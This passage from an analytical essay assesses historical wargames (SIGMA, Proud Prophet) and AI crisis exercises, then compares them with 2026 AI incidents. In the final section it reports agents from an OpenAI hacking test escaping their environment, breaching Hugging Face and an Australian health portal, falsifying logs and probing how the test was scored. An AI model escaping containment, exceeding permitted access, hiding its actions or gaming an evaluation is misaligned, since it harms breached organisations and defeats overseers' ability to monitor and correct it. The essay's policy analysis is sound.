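SIGMA had advantages that organisers of AI exercises would like to have. Senior officials played in it, and according to Schneider and Ganz's *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (2024), its reports reached cabinet members. Its results also stayed similar when the scenarios, rules and players changed. In the 1962 game, Red's players said they meant to win even if it took years, while Blue's seemed to want only to avoid losing.

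Historians disagree about whether President Johnson knew the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they got past Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. The Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that Robert Johnson believed the President probably read them. Even if he did, his advisers gave him little reason to dwell on them. According to Ford, they held repeated conferences on attacking the North in the spring of 1964 without mentioning SIGMA I or Robert Johnson's study.

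Some of the most powerful players had also dismissed the results. Bundy thought the conclusion "too harsh". LeMay objected that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara objected that they put human emotions above rational calculations of damage. These objections were self-serving but not absurd. In the games, Control decided how much damage the North suffered, and Red's players decided how much it could bear. LeMay also wanted a short, overwhelming attack, whereas the policy under discussion was gradual. A player could therefore accept that gradual bombing had failed in the game and conclude that the United States should bomb harder.

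Schneider and Ganz name McCone among the players who lost confidence in bombing and escalation because of the SIGMA games. But according to Ford's history, McCone argued in May 1964, a month after SIGMA I, that air attacks would be more decisive than ground troops and possibly conclusive. In April 1965 he was still complaining that the planned strikes were too modest to force Hanoi to change course. He reportedly hated wargames and went to only one session of SIGMA II, so the games probably didn't shape his views much.

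A few weeks after SIGMA I, George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, why the government was considering air strikes that had proved ineffective in the game. Rusk apparently never answered. In October Ball wrote a 67-page critique of the policy, which drew on Robert Johnson's study. William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state who would lead the November working group, then circulated a 42-page paper that, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on these documents, did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

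The largest obstacle was probably that neither the games nor the study offered a way to save South Vietnam. Robert Johnson admitted that his group had no better strategy. He told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers felt they had no alternative because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead quickly to a communist takeover.

Their reasoning depends on the chance *p* that bombing saves South Vietnam, the value *V* of saving it, and the extra harm *K* from losing after escalating instead of before. If the only other choice is defeat, bombing is better when *pV* > (1 − *p*)*K*. With a 10% chance of success, the value of saving South Vietnam has to be more than nine times the extra harm from failure. Officials could therefore believe the games and still bomb if they thought *K* was small. Robert Johnson's group had warned that failure could do more harm after bombing because the United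 States would be more deeply committed. This warning, more than the poor odds, should have changed the decision.

### Games said to have changed policy

People who ask whether a game "worked" often confuse whether it predicted events accurately with whether it changed policy. Officials ignored SIGMA, but that did not make its players' forecasts less accurate. A game can also change policy without being accurate, if officials find it frightening or already want a reason to change course.

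Proud Prophet, a secret American game played in June 1983, is the usual example of a game that influenced government decisions. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the political scientist Paul Bracken describes players testing existing American ideas for a war with the Soviet Union, including limited nuclear strikes. The simulated fighting escalated to an all-out nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of deaths. According to Bracken, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part, and the game led the Reagan administration to abandon some of these ideas and its loose talk about nuclear war.

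Such a game would plausibly shake a defence secretary, but the claim that it changed policy is open to dispute. President Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons. Later in 1983 he learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, and he faced a large public movement against the arms race. Any of these could explain why he took a softer tone in 1984. To show that Proud Prophet influenced policy, historians would need something like a memo in which an official changes a war plan and cites the game as the reason.

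Nobody can check Proud Prophet as a forecast either, because no such war followed. If the game helped prevent one, it also removed the chance to find out whether a limited strike would have escalated. AI exercises will often have the same problem. For example, a game about rogue AI might persuade Washington and Beijing to set up a private channel, which they then use to settle a crisis peacefully. The game would have been very useful, but nobody would know whether its players were right about what would have happened without the channel.

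### How officials handled nuclear weapons

Officials' play is easier to compare with later conduct on the question of nuclear use, because many Cold War games let players use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of games involving senior US officials. Players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would be more effective.

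The restraint in these games is consistent with history. Ludvik (2019) notes in his review of the study, *Article Review 120*, that the historical answer to the question in the study's title is an almost unqualified no. The match is weak support for games as a forecasting method, because someone who predicted "no nuclear use" in every crisis since 1945 would have been right every time without knowing anything about the crises.

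The players' reasons are more valuable, because historians have few records of leaders seriously debating a nuclear strike. SIGMA II and the real planning for Vietnam allow a small comparison, since in both cases officials raised nuclear use in private and did not choose it. In the game, the commander in the Pacific asked for permission to use tactical nuclear weapons in extreme cases and was refused, and Blue's players disagreed about whether to use them against China. Two months later, William Bundy quietly asked two members of the real working group to find out whether the United States might face a choice between defeat and nuclear use. He thought using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, and the group did not pursue the question.

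Players did not always show restraint, even within one institution. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that when two divisions of RAND played political-military games in the 1950s, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A reader who had seen only one division's games could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about how players in general behave. The senior officials in Pauly's records are a better guide to a real cabinet than either group because they came from one. The later experiment on cyberattacks against nuclear command also found restraint among a much more varied set of people.

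The reasons Pauly found for nuclear restraint do not all apply to AI. Fear of retaliation restrains a government that expects its victim to identify it and hit back. An official who thinks sabotage of a rival's data centre would look like an accident has less to fear, so restraint with nuclear weapons does not reliably predict restraint with sabotage. Concern about reputation would also apply more to an open missile strike than to a secret cyberattack.

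### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, the year of the two Vietnam games, three RAND researchers argued by internal mail about what such games were good for. Robert Levine criticized gaming, while William Jones and Thomas Schelling, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2005, defended it. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) explains that Levine republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) because he believed the dispute was still relevant.

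Levine worried that people would use a game's results as evidence when they had no such value. He thought there was a substantial chance that someone would read a report's wording as a confirmed conclusion about policy if it could be read that way. Ball did something similar with SIGMA I when he told Rusk that the game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness" of air attacks. Ball was right about the attacks, but one game with two moves could not demonstrate that they were ineffective. If Red's players had given in, Rostow could have cited the game just as confidently for the opposite conclusion, which was wrong.

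Schelling defended games on the grounds that they can reveal possibilities that even a careful analyst working alone would not think of. An opponent who wants to win will find some of these and act on them. In SIGMA II, Blue had prepared for a contest of bombs and troops, but then had to cope with a leak about nuclear weapons and a diplomatic campaign in Thailand. An American planner might never have listed these as North Vietnamese responses to an air strike.

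The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a game can reveal a real possibility without showing how likely it is. But Levine also argued that gaming introduces biases that make it a poor source of hypotheses, and on this he and Schelling disagree. If the organisers leave out an important actor or the players share a blind spot, the game may draw everyone's attention to the wrong possibilities and make them vivid.

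SIGMA doesn't settle whether games have the advantage Schelling claimed, because its best-known result, that the North would answer bombing by escalating, was already in Robert Johnson's report. If games do have that advantage, it should show up in less obvious moves, such as the leak. Researchers could test this by giving a scenario to two randomly chosen sets of experts. One set would play it, and the other would spend the same time writing lists of ideas. Other specialists, unaware of which set had produced each idea, would then judge which ideas were both plausible and new. The same test would suit AI exercises, many of which are presented as ways to discover such ideas.

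### The games people remember

SIGMA's fame is a reason not to treat it as typical. The Pentagon ran four or five political-military games a year in the 1960s, or roughly 24 to 30 over the six years of the SIGMA series. If each had a 10% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about three of 30 would, and the chance of at least one would be 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). Writers tend to cover those few rather than the games in which an expected crisis never came.

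One game in the SIGMA series matched events less well. SIGMA I-66 assumed that a hungry and weakened North Vietnam had agreed to scale down the war, which did not happen. The organisers chose that premise, so the players weren't wrong to follow it. But anyone scoring the series by how well its scenarios matched events would have to count this mismatch as well as the match on the landing of the Marines.

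Policy also affects which games' predictions can be tested. The SIGMA players' prediction about bombing could be proved right only because the government bombed. If Johnson had taken their result seriously and stayed out of the war, the games would now be obscure, and critics could say that Control had been too pessimistic. Many of the warnings known to have come true are therefore ones that leaders ignored, which makes officials look more foolish than a complete record would. Schneider and Ganz draw a parallel with recent games about Taiwan, which have also warned of a long and costly war. If the United States and China avoid such a war, nobody will be able to check those warnings either.

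Secrecy removes more of the evidence. The Hoover Institution's archive includes the *SIGMA I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, the forms that archivists leave in a file in place of documents they have withheld. Censors have blacked out most of the role assignments in the SIGMA II record. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team, but other accounts put him on the American side. The difference matters because a chairman of the Joint Chiefs who had argued Hanoi's case himself would be a much more striking example of a leader ignoring a game. Ford wrote his article in the mid-1980s, but the CIA did not release it until 2014.

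The missing records could make games look more or less accurate than they were. Historians are more likely to request files on games they have heard of, which favours the successes, but officials might keep an accurate game secret for longer because it deals with a plan that is still in use. A fair score would start from a complete list of games, including those whose contents remain classified. Researchers could then count how often the players' main decisions matched later events in the games they can read, and see how many games the count leaves out. Organisers of AI exercises could make this much easier for future historians by publishing a dated list of every run, with the players' decisions, before anyone knows which ones will match later events.

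## How design choices bias results

After the first SIGMA game of 1964, General LeMay complained that the organisers had rigged it against bombing, while two CIA officers thought it had been too favourable to the side that bombed. Both complaints were about the game's design, so running it again would not have resolved either. Over 40 runs, the luck of the dice roughly averages out, but the bias from a rule that favours racing remains because the rule applies in every run.

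Organisers of AI exercises have rarely run the same game with and without a design feature that might bias the results. Analysts therefore usually have to infer the direction of a bias from how the feature would affect players, with a few observations of play as support.

### Starting in the middle of a crisis

Smith and colleagues explain that RAND's Day After exercises open with a crisis because the designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents, not through laws passed in advance. The designers may well be right, but a game that begins in the cabinet room leaves out every incident that somebody settled earlier with a phone call or a software patch. If lower-level officials defuse nine dangerous incidents in ten, and half of the rest lead to a military threat, players will threaten force in half of all games, although only 5% of incidents end that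 way. Opening with a crisis pushes results towards confrontation when the suspect is a rival state, and towards cooperation when the suspect is a rogue AI, because the two governments then have a common enemy.

A premise of imminent AGI pushes players more consistently towards racing. It leaves little time to build trust and makes a strike on a rival's data centres look worthwhile. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the designers of Intelligence Rising sped up AI progress partly to surprise players and partly because a slower game would have run into decades whose geopolitics nobody could describe. The pace was chosen for convenience rather than as a forecast, but everything the players negotiated depended on it.

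Organisers could tell half of their groups that AGI is a year away and the other half that it is ten years away. This would double the number of runs, and some of the ten-year sessions would be dull. The players might commission a study and adjourn. That would be informative, but it would be hard to convince senior officials that the session was worth their time.

### Rules that decide the outcome

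Intelligence Rising's victory conditions, limit of two policy actions per round and research bonuses for whoever is ahead all encourage teams to race. The designers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss. At least one simplification has the opposite effect. The game follows a few giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups have led much of the real development. This makes a pause easier to agree on in the game, because fewer companies have to accept it.

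An easy way to find out how much the rules contribute to a result is to choose the players' actions by rolling dice. If companies outpace governments in 85% of the games with people and 80% of the random games, the rules produce nearly all of the result, but if the random figure is 40%, the players' choices matter a great deal. The test requires a written list of possible actions and someone to rule on each of them.

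*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) reports that critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody could replicate them, and that rigid games normally exclude any alternative the designers had not included. Shubik and Brewer's answer was a one-player computer game with partly flexible rules. Such a game is easier to repeat, but it loses the argument between people that most AI exercises exist to produce.

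### The adjudicator as the strongest player

Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that the usual methods of adjudicating wargames give unreliable results on new problems for which there is little experience or data. He blames organisers for assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are really the dominant players, and for treating the players' decisions as the game's main output. His examples of new problems were information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, but an AI crisis fits at least as well.

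The adjudicator's influence on the outcome grows with each ruling. Suppose war breaks out only if a theft succeeds, the victim notices, hawks win the argument in Congress and a blockade holds. An adjudicator who gives each event a 60% chance will produce a war in about 13% of games (0.6⁴), while one who gives each a 40% chance will produce a war in less than 3%.

This bias can push either way, depending on what the facilitator believes. The people who run race games tend to think that AI is dangerous and that states will fight over it, so their honest guesses probably lean towards successful attacks and failed safety measures. Intelligence Rising's three facilitators admit to steering the story in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They note that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that they found new facilitators through their professional networks.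 Facilitators recruited this way may not make the rulings much more varied.

Rigid adjudication removes the facilitator's discretion by applying the same system in every situation. It is fast if the system works well, according to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, published by CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre. But someone has to write rules for events that have never happened, so the guesswork is done before the game instead of during it. I would rather have two adjudicators with opposing views write down their odds separately before each roll, and publish both sets so readers can see which results depended on whose odds. This would mean paying a second expert and adding a few minutes to each ruling, which is a lot in a half-hour round.

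### Players who already worry about AI

At least one team advocated for AI safety in almost every game of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the players' biases or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Players who worry about AI push a game towards caution and agreements, but they can also push it towards racing, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to fear coming second. As players' knowledge of AI risk grew over the years, the games focused more on races and the difficulty of coordination.

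The size of the effect depends on how differently worried and unworried people would choose. If 90% of worried people and 50% of the others would ask Beijing for help against a rogue AI, then 82% would ask in a game where four in five players are worried, compared with 58% in a cabinet where one in five is. Real groups do not simply average their members' opinions, so the gap between their decisions could be larger or smaller.

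Political scientists have tested more generally whether ordinary people can stand in for officials. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review covered 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians and military officers, and on a public or convenience sample. Only 19 of 162 effects differed significantly between the groups after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer also found that the two groups' foreign policy opinions were much more alike after he adjusted for demographic characteristics.

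Kertzer's review is encouraging for organisers who can't get officials, but two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither of them. After removing placebos and other unsuitable cases, Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, counted only 28 treatments that had significantly affected the public and 30 that had significantly affected the elites. The two groups differed in 19 of the 30 that affected the elites. That share probably exaggerates the real gap, because choosing treatments with clear effects on elites also selects those in which the elites happened to react strongly by chance. Even so, organisers can't rely on the review to show that analysts and students would react to an AI crisis as ministers would.

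Holding office may also affect the results less than being interested in AI, as most players in these games are. Organisers could record each player's views on AI before play and recruit some sceptics. But sceptics have less reason to attend, and a player who thinks the premise is silly can take up much of a two-hour session arguing against it.

### Americans and Britons playing China

Players bias a game towards cooperation if they picture a cautious Beijing, as those in Intelligence Rising usually did, and towards racing if they picture one bent on domination. Designers usually worry about mirror-imaging, in which players assume that foreigners think as they do, but players can also go wrong by assuming that foreigners are nothing like them.

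*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues 2025) provides evidence of this second kind of error. It used surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that the elites systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The journal version (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues 2026) attributes the mistake mainly to stereotyping and not to projection, which is assuming that others think as you do. If experts hold stereotypes about their own voters, they probably hold them about the Chinese leadership too. Warning players not to think like Americans won't fix this, and it may encourage them to play a caricature.

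The Americans who played Hanoi in 1964 judged its resolve correctly, so players can sometimes portray a foreign government accurately. An organiser could give the same American offer to two China teams, perhaps one of Western specialists and one of Chinese scholars. If the teams answered differently, readers would know that the result depended on how China was portrayed. But specialists are scarce, and two teams that have read the same books may agree and both be wrong.

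### The clock

A short game with a known end pushes players towards racing each other and breaking promises, as the last rounds of Intelligence Rising showed. The time limit may not be the only cause, since the most powerful AI also tends to arrive near the end of the game. A real government might behave just as badly when that AI arrives, even with years still ahead of it.

Ending the game at random would separate the two explanations. If the facilitator rolls a die after each round and stops the game with a probability of one in four, the game lasts four rounds on average, and players never know which round is the last. However, a quarter of the games would end after the first round and about 24% would go beyond the fifth, and a client with only an afternoon available may find either length unacceptable. Continuing play past the arrival of AGI would also remove the abrupt endpoint, but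 the facilitator would then have to invent a world that nobody understands, which gives the facilitator's beliefs even more influence.

Compressing time also removes some slow influences on governments. When a round covers two years, players have no time to receive a second intelligence report, learn that a rumour was wrong or regret a threat they made on the first day. Most of these influences favour restraint, but slow negotiation does not, because a race that lasts one year would end before negotiators finished a treaty that takes three years to write.

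### Missing legislatures, publics and bureaucracies

Leaving the legislature out of a game makes cooperation look easier, because the American team can sign a treaty in minutes, whereas a real president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve one. It can also make war, secret sabotage and the seizure of a company look easier, because nobody has to win a vote, find the money or persuade a reluctant agency. Which effect is larger depends on what the game is about. A game about ratifying an AI pause probably overstates the chance of cooperation, while one about a surprise cyberattack probably overstates the chance of conflict.

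Intelligence Rising includes some domestic politics. American teams sometimes spent their actions purely on winning the next election, and AI became the decisive election issue in only a few games, late in play. The facilitator and the players still had to guess what voters wanted. Kertzer and colleagues' findings suggest that even well-informed players would overestimate public opposition to international cooperation. In an experiment, elites also underestimated how strongly the public responds to cues from international organisations. A player who drops an inspection treaty because voters would hate it may be reacting to opposition that doesn't exist, which would bias the game against cooperation.

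Before the game, organisers could survey voters about the agreements players are likely to reach and give the adjudicator the results. Surveys cost money, and opinions voters hold in calm times may change after an attack on Los Angeles. Assigning a player to be Congress is cheaper, but it slows the game and makes the outcome depend on that person.

### Prepared options and low stakes

A list of options draws players' attention to the options on it, so a mostly coercive list biases results towards confrontation and a mostly diplomatic one towards cooperation. The Day After exercises give players prepared courses of action. This format is realistic, since real cabinets also work from staff papers, but researchers wrote the options.

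Free play avoids this problem but depends on what the players can think of, and Intelligence Rising's government teams struggled to invent good regulations. In 2023 its designers added a "Policy Tree" based on recent AI governance research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their study of 43 games. Comparing regulation in the two sets of games would give a useful first estimate of how strongly a menu guides players, though the players and the state of AI also changed. RAND could run a cleaner test by having players write down their own advice before they see the staff's options. This would take perhaps ten minutes of the two-hour session, and free answers are harder to compare across groups.

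Low personal stakes make players more willing both to escalate and to make concessions. They won't die in a war they start or have to answer to Congress for giving away America's lead. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters in AI games. Players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons in the Cold War games and in later experiments shows that imaginary disasters still carry some weight with them. But nuclear weapons carry a strong taboo, so players may show less restraint about sabotaging a data centre, which they would feel no taboo against.

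Organizers could ask players to defend their decisions afterwards in front of serving officials. This would raise the stakes a little, but people who expect questions tend to play it safe, and players in an exploratory game need to try some bad ideas.

### Sponsors, bosses and senior players

The people with the most power over a game can spoil it. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) identifies three sources of danger: the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead the teams, and the sponsor. He watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative forced through changes halfway, and analysts could no longer connect events before the changes with those after.

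Some sponsors already have an answer they want to promote. Downes-Martin points to three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly. He accepts that all three may be present around an important wargame, and they can also distort the work of people who would never commit fraud.

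His main remedy is for the director to interview the sponsor in person for about an hour before designing the game. The director asks what the sponsor wants and why, why they don't already have it, and when they are due to leave their job. If superiors later insist on a change, the director should record the change and its likely effects in the report. He also recommends funding outside the sponsor's control. These safeguards depend on that funding and on a director willing to stand up to a general.

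Bartels's guide in War on the Rocks advises designers to work as closely as possible with sponsors and follow their preferences. This seems to contradict the earlier advice, but designers can follow both if the sponsor chooses the question and the designer chooses the method.

In AI exercises this division is hard to maintain because the same people often commission the game, design it, run it and write the report. RAND's centre started the Day After series on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and gifts. The donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-standing funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. Smith and colleagues state that donors have no influence over findings, and two other colleagues reviewed their report. Downes-Martin would presumably approve of the funding. But donors can affect the overall body of evidence without influencing any findings,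 by paying for games about rogue AI and not for games about AI that falls short of expectations.

A private donor and the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, funded the study of Intelligence Rising. The game now belongs to a charity that exists partly to raise awareness of AI risks. The facilitators earned a fixed rate for paid games and ran roughly half the games unpaid, so they had little financial reason to prefer a particular ending. The choice of subject probably biases the results more. Games in which AI is powerful and dangerous give players stronger reasons both to race and to cooperate, and they take the place of games in which governments mostly ignore AI.

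Selective publication can also bias the evidence. RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations, but its published reports cover at most 102 games. Many of the others were probably briefings or training sessions, and nothing suggests that RAND has hidden awkward results, but outsiders can't check. Organisers could make checking easier by registering each game's question, and what would count as an answer, before play. Some clients would refuse, and some officials will only play if their participation stays secret.

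### The main exercises side by side

The last column of the table is a judgement about the net effect of each design, not a measurement.

| Exercise | Who played | Who played the rival | Who adjudicated | What the premise assumed | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people working or training in AI | Other players, mostly European or American | One or two of the designers | Fast AI progress, with companies ahead unless governments act | Racing, especially in the last round |
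| AI Futures Project's exercise | AI researchers and other invited players | Other players, with one more playing the AI | A facilitator, often from the project | Superintelligence within a few years | Racing, unless the run starts with a willing US government |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Analysts, with about a third from government | Nobody | Nobody; a script fixed the second turn | Rogue AI has attacked many countries | Confrontation in the first turn, cooperation in the second |
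| RAND, Two Moonshots | RAND's invited players | Nobody | Nobody; a script | China is sprinting for AGI within a year | Racing |
| RAND, Cyber Surprise | Analysts and some former senior officials | Nobody | Nobody; a script | A Chinese AI is closing off US intelligence access | Escalation |
| European cabinet exercises | Senior officials | Nobody; the attackers were criminals | Nobody; a script | A company backed by the government made the misused model | Away from racing, since no state is a rival |
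| CSIS game on Taiwan | Members of Congress | An AI agent | CSIS, under its own rules | A Chinese military exercise has begun | Conflict, since the agent could only attack |
| Game reported by TIME | Former officials, academics and AI researchers | Other players | A moderator | Two states are racing to AGI in 2026 | Racing |

Most of the designs push players towards racing or conflict, so similar results across them are weaker evidence that states will race than they seem. Results that go against a design's bias are more informative. Intelligence Rising rewards winning and ends at a known time, yet players in a few games still agreed to slow down or to build AI jointly. Those games are evidence that informed people can find such a deal, and they should count for more than the many games in which players failed to find one. The call for Chinese help in Robot Insurgency is less informative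 because it fit the bias of the game's second turn.

### When a game is only meant to teach

Designers can fairly reply that they never claimed most of these games were representative. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming is not a method for finding solutions and that a good game produces better understanding. Like a fire drill, a game can be useful even if the event it rehearses is unlikely. For example, a cabinet that rehearses a rogue AI attack can discover that it has no safe telephone line.

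A game's teaching purpose no longer justifies its design choices once somebody uses the results as evidence about the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, but they also conclude that good futures "almost always require coordination" between competitors. They advise governments to assess early whether they might need to nationalise AI companies. Both conclusions may be right, but "almost always" describes a frequency from a game whose designers chose the odds.

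Design choices can also distort what players learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in players' beliefs and plan to publish a separate study of those changes using surveys and interviews. Some of what players learn may be true, such as that AI models are easy to steal. But a player who concludes that rivals always cheat at the end has learned about the last round of a game, and may apply that lesson to a real negotiation. The risk is greatest with officials, whom organisers most want to teach.

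Exercises used for preparation also need some realism. A government can't plan for every scenario, so to choose between preparing for rogue AI and preparing for mass unemployment, it has to estimate how likely each is, just as fire drills are justified partly by insurers' data on how often buildings burn.

Repeating a format can narrow what planners prepare for. According to War on the Rocks, organisations short of time may reuse old designs even where another approach would suit the job better, which may be harmless for educating players but not for innovation. RAND's two-turn format is convenient for busy officials, but it will never show a crisis that builds over eighteen months without a meeting at which anyone has to decide.

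Designers also point out that a game is only one source of evidence. An essay in War on the Rocks recommends combining games with modelling and exercises, and planning from the start how they will fit together. Combining methods corrects a game's bias only if the other methods don't share it.

Some designers, such as Gruetzemacher and colleagues, disclose their biases in detail. Readers can then tell which way to adjust a result, but not by how much. If the designers made governments slow, for example, readers still need to see a few games with fast governments to estimate how much that choice affected the result.

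## Government responses to the AI incidents of 2026 compared with the games

Designers can identify the direction of a game's bias, but only real events can show how much its players' behavior differed from that of governments. The first events that allowed this comparison came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents entered computer systems without permission. By May 2026, RAND had finished the games described in its published reports, and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising had ended two years earlier, so none of those players knew about the incidents.

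### The incidents and the first responses

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. Nearly 700 agents broke in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

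Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal and opened non-public files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported that month that the company had paused the training of its latest models within hours.

Washington's public response was mild. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*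 describes the policy as making the companies promise to "self-police" instead of regulating them.

In November the United States had a scare that resembled the opening of a RAND game. A nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, a Microsoft outage hit hundreds of millions of users, and the National Security Agency's network went down temporarily. On 18 November the top US intelligence official said these were separate failures associated with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Cybersecurity experts suspected companies had been rushing to patch weaknesses that AI tools make easier to find, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026).

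### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had been talking about an emergency channel for AI since 2023. When a large US delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Four attendees gave this account to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

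Talks between the United States and China revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The confirmation came almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

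On 20 September, at a meeting in New York, the United States proposed to China that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Five days later the White House announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November.

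Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when talks on them would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said both presidents also wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

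It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. By late November there appeared to be no public account of a separate session, though the hour-long meeting of the two presidents may have counted as the exchange. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings through the channel, but the governments had not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

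### Six points of comparison

| | In the games | In 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of attribution | Players advised the President before anyone knew who was responsible | OpenAI identified its own agents within nine days of the start of the attack | Mismatch |
| Dependence on companies | Officials could not check what developers told them | Governments relied largely on OpenAI to learn what its agents had done | Match |
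| Suspicion of a rival state | Players suspected China early, and favoured confrontation if it was guilty | OpenAI took responsibility before suspicion of China could build up | Untested |
| Contact with China | Players wanted a private channel, set up in advance | The two governments agreed to create one | Match |
| Shutdown measures | Players wanted to cut off networks and data centres | OpenAI paused some of its own work, with no known government order | Untested |
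| Voluntary or binding rules | Government teams regulated late and in reaction to events | Washington settled for a voluntary accord | Match |

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency learn after a week of game time who attacked Los Angeles, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers seven days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The similar timing means little, because the game's designers chose the interval. In the first turn, the players recommend a response without knowing who the attacker is, and no cabinet is known to have faced that choice in July.

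Attribution was easy this time because the agents came from OpenAI's own test, and OpenAI had records of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 report on the attack that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The players in Robot Insurgency could only guess at the goals of the agents in the game. If somebody had downloaded an open model and run it on stolen computers, investigators would have had no such records, and the first week might have looked much more like the game.

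**Dependence on companies.** The European officials who played cabinets in 2026 had to rely on what a developer chose to tell them, and so did real governments. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but Australia might not have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known about the breach if the company had not disclosed it, according to *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet. In September OpenAI still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, though it was working on one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

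This match matters more in practice than as a test of the games, since anyone who knew that companies hold the logs could have predicted it without a game. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A warning can fail at any step. If companies promptly report 80% of incidents, Washington passes on 70% of those reports and Beijing believes 60% of what it receives, only about a third of incidents lead to an effective warning (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34).

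Whether anyone used the channel would also depend on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover the Hugging Face attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would probably exclude the Hugging Face attack. The breach in Australia might not meet either threshold, since Australia is not a party to the arrangement.

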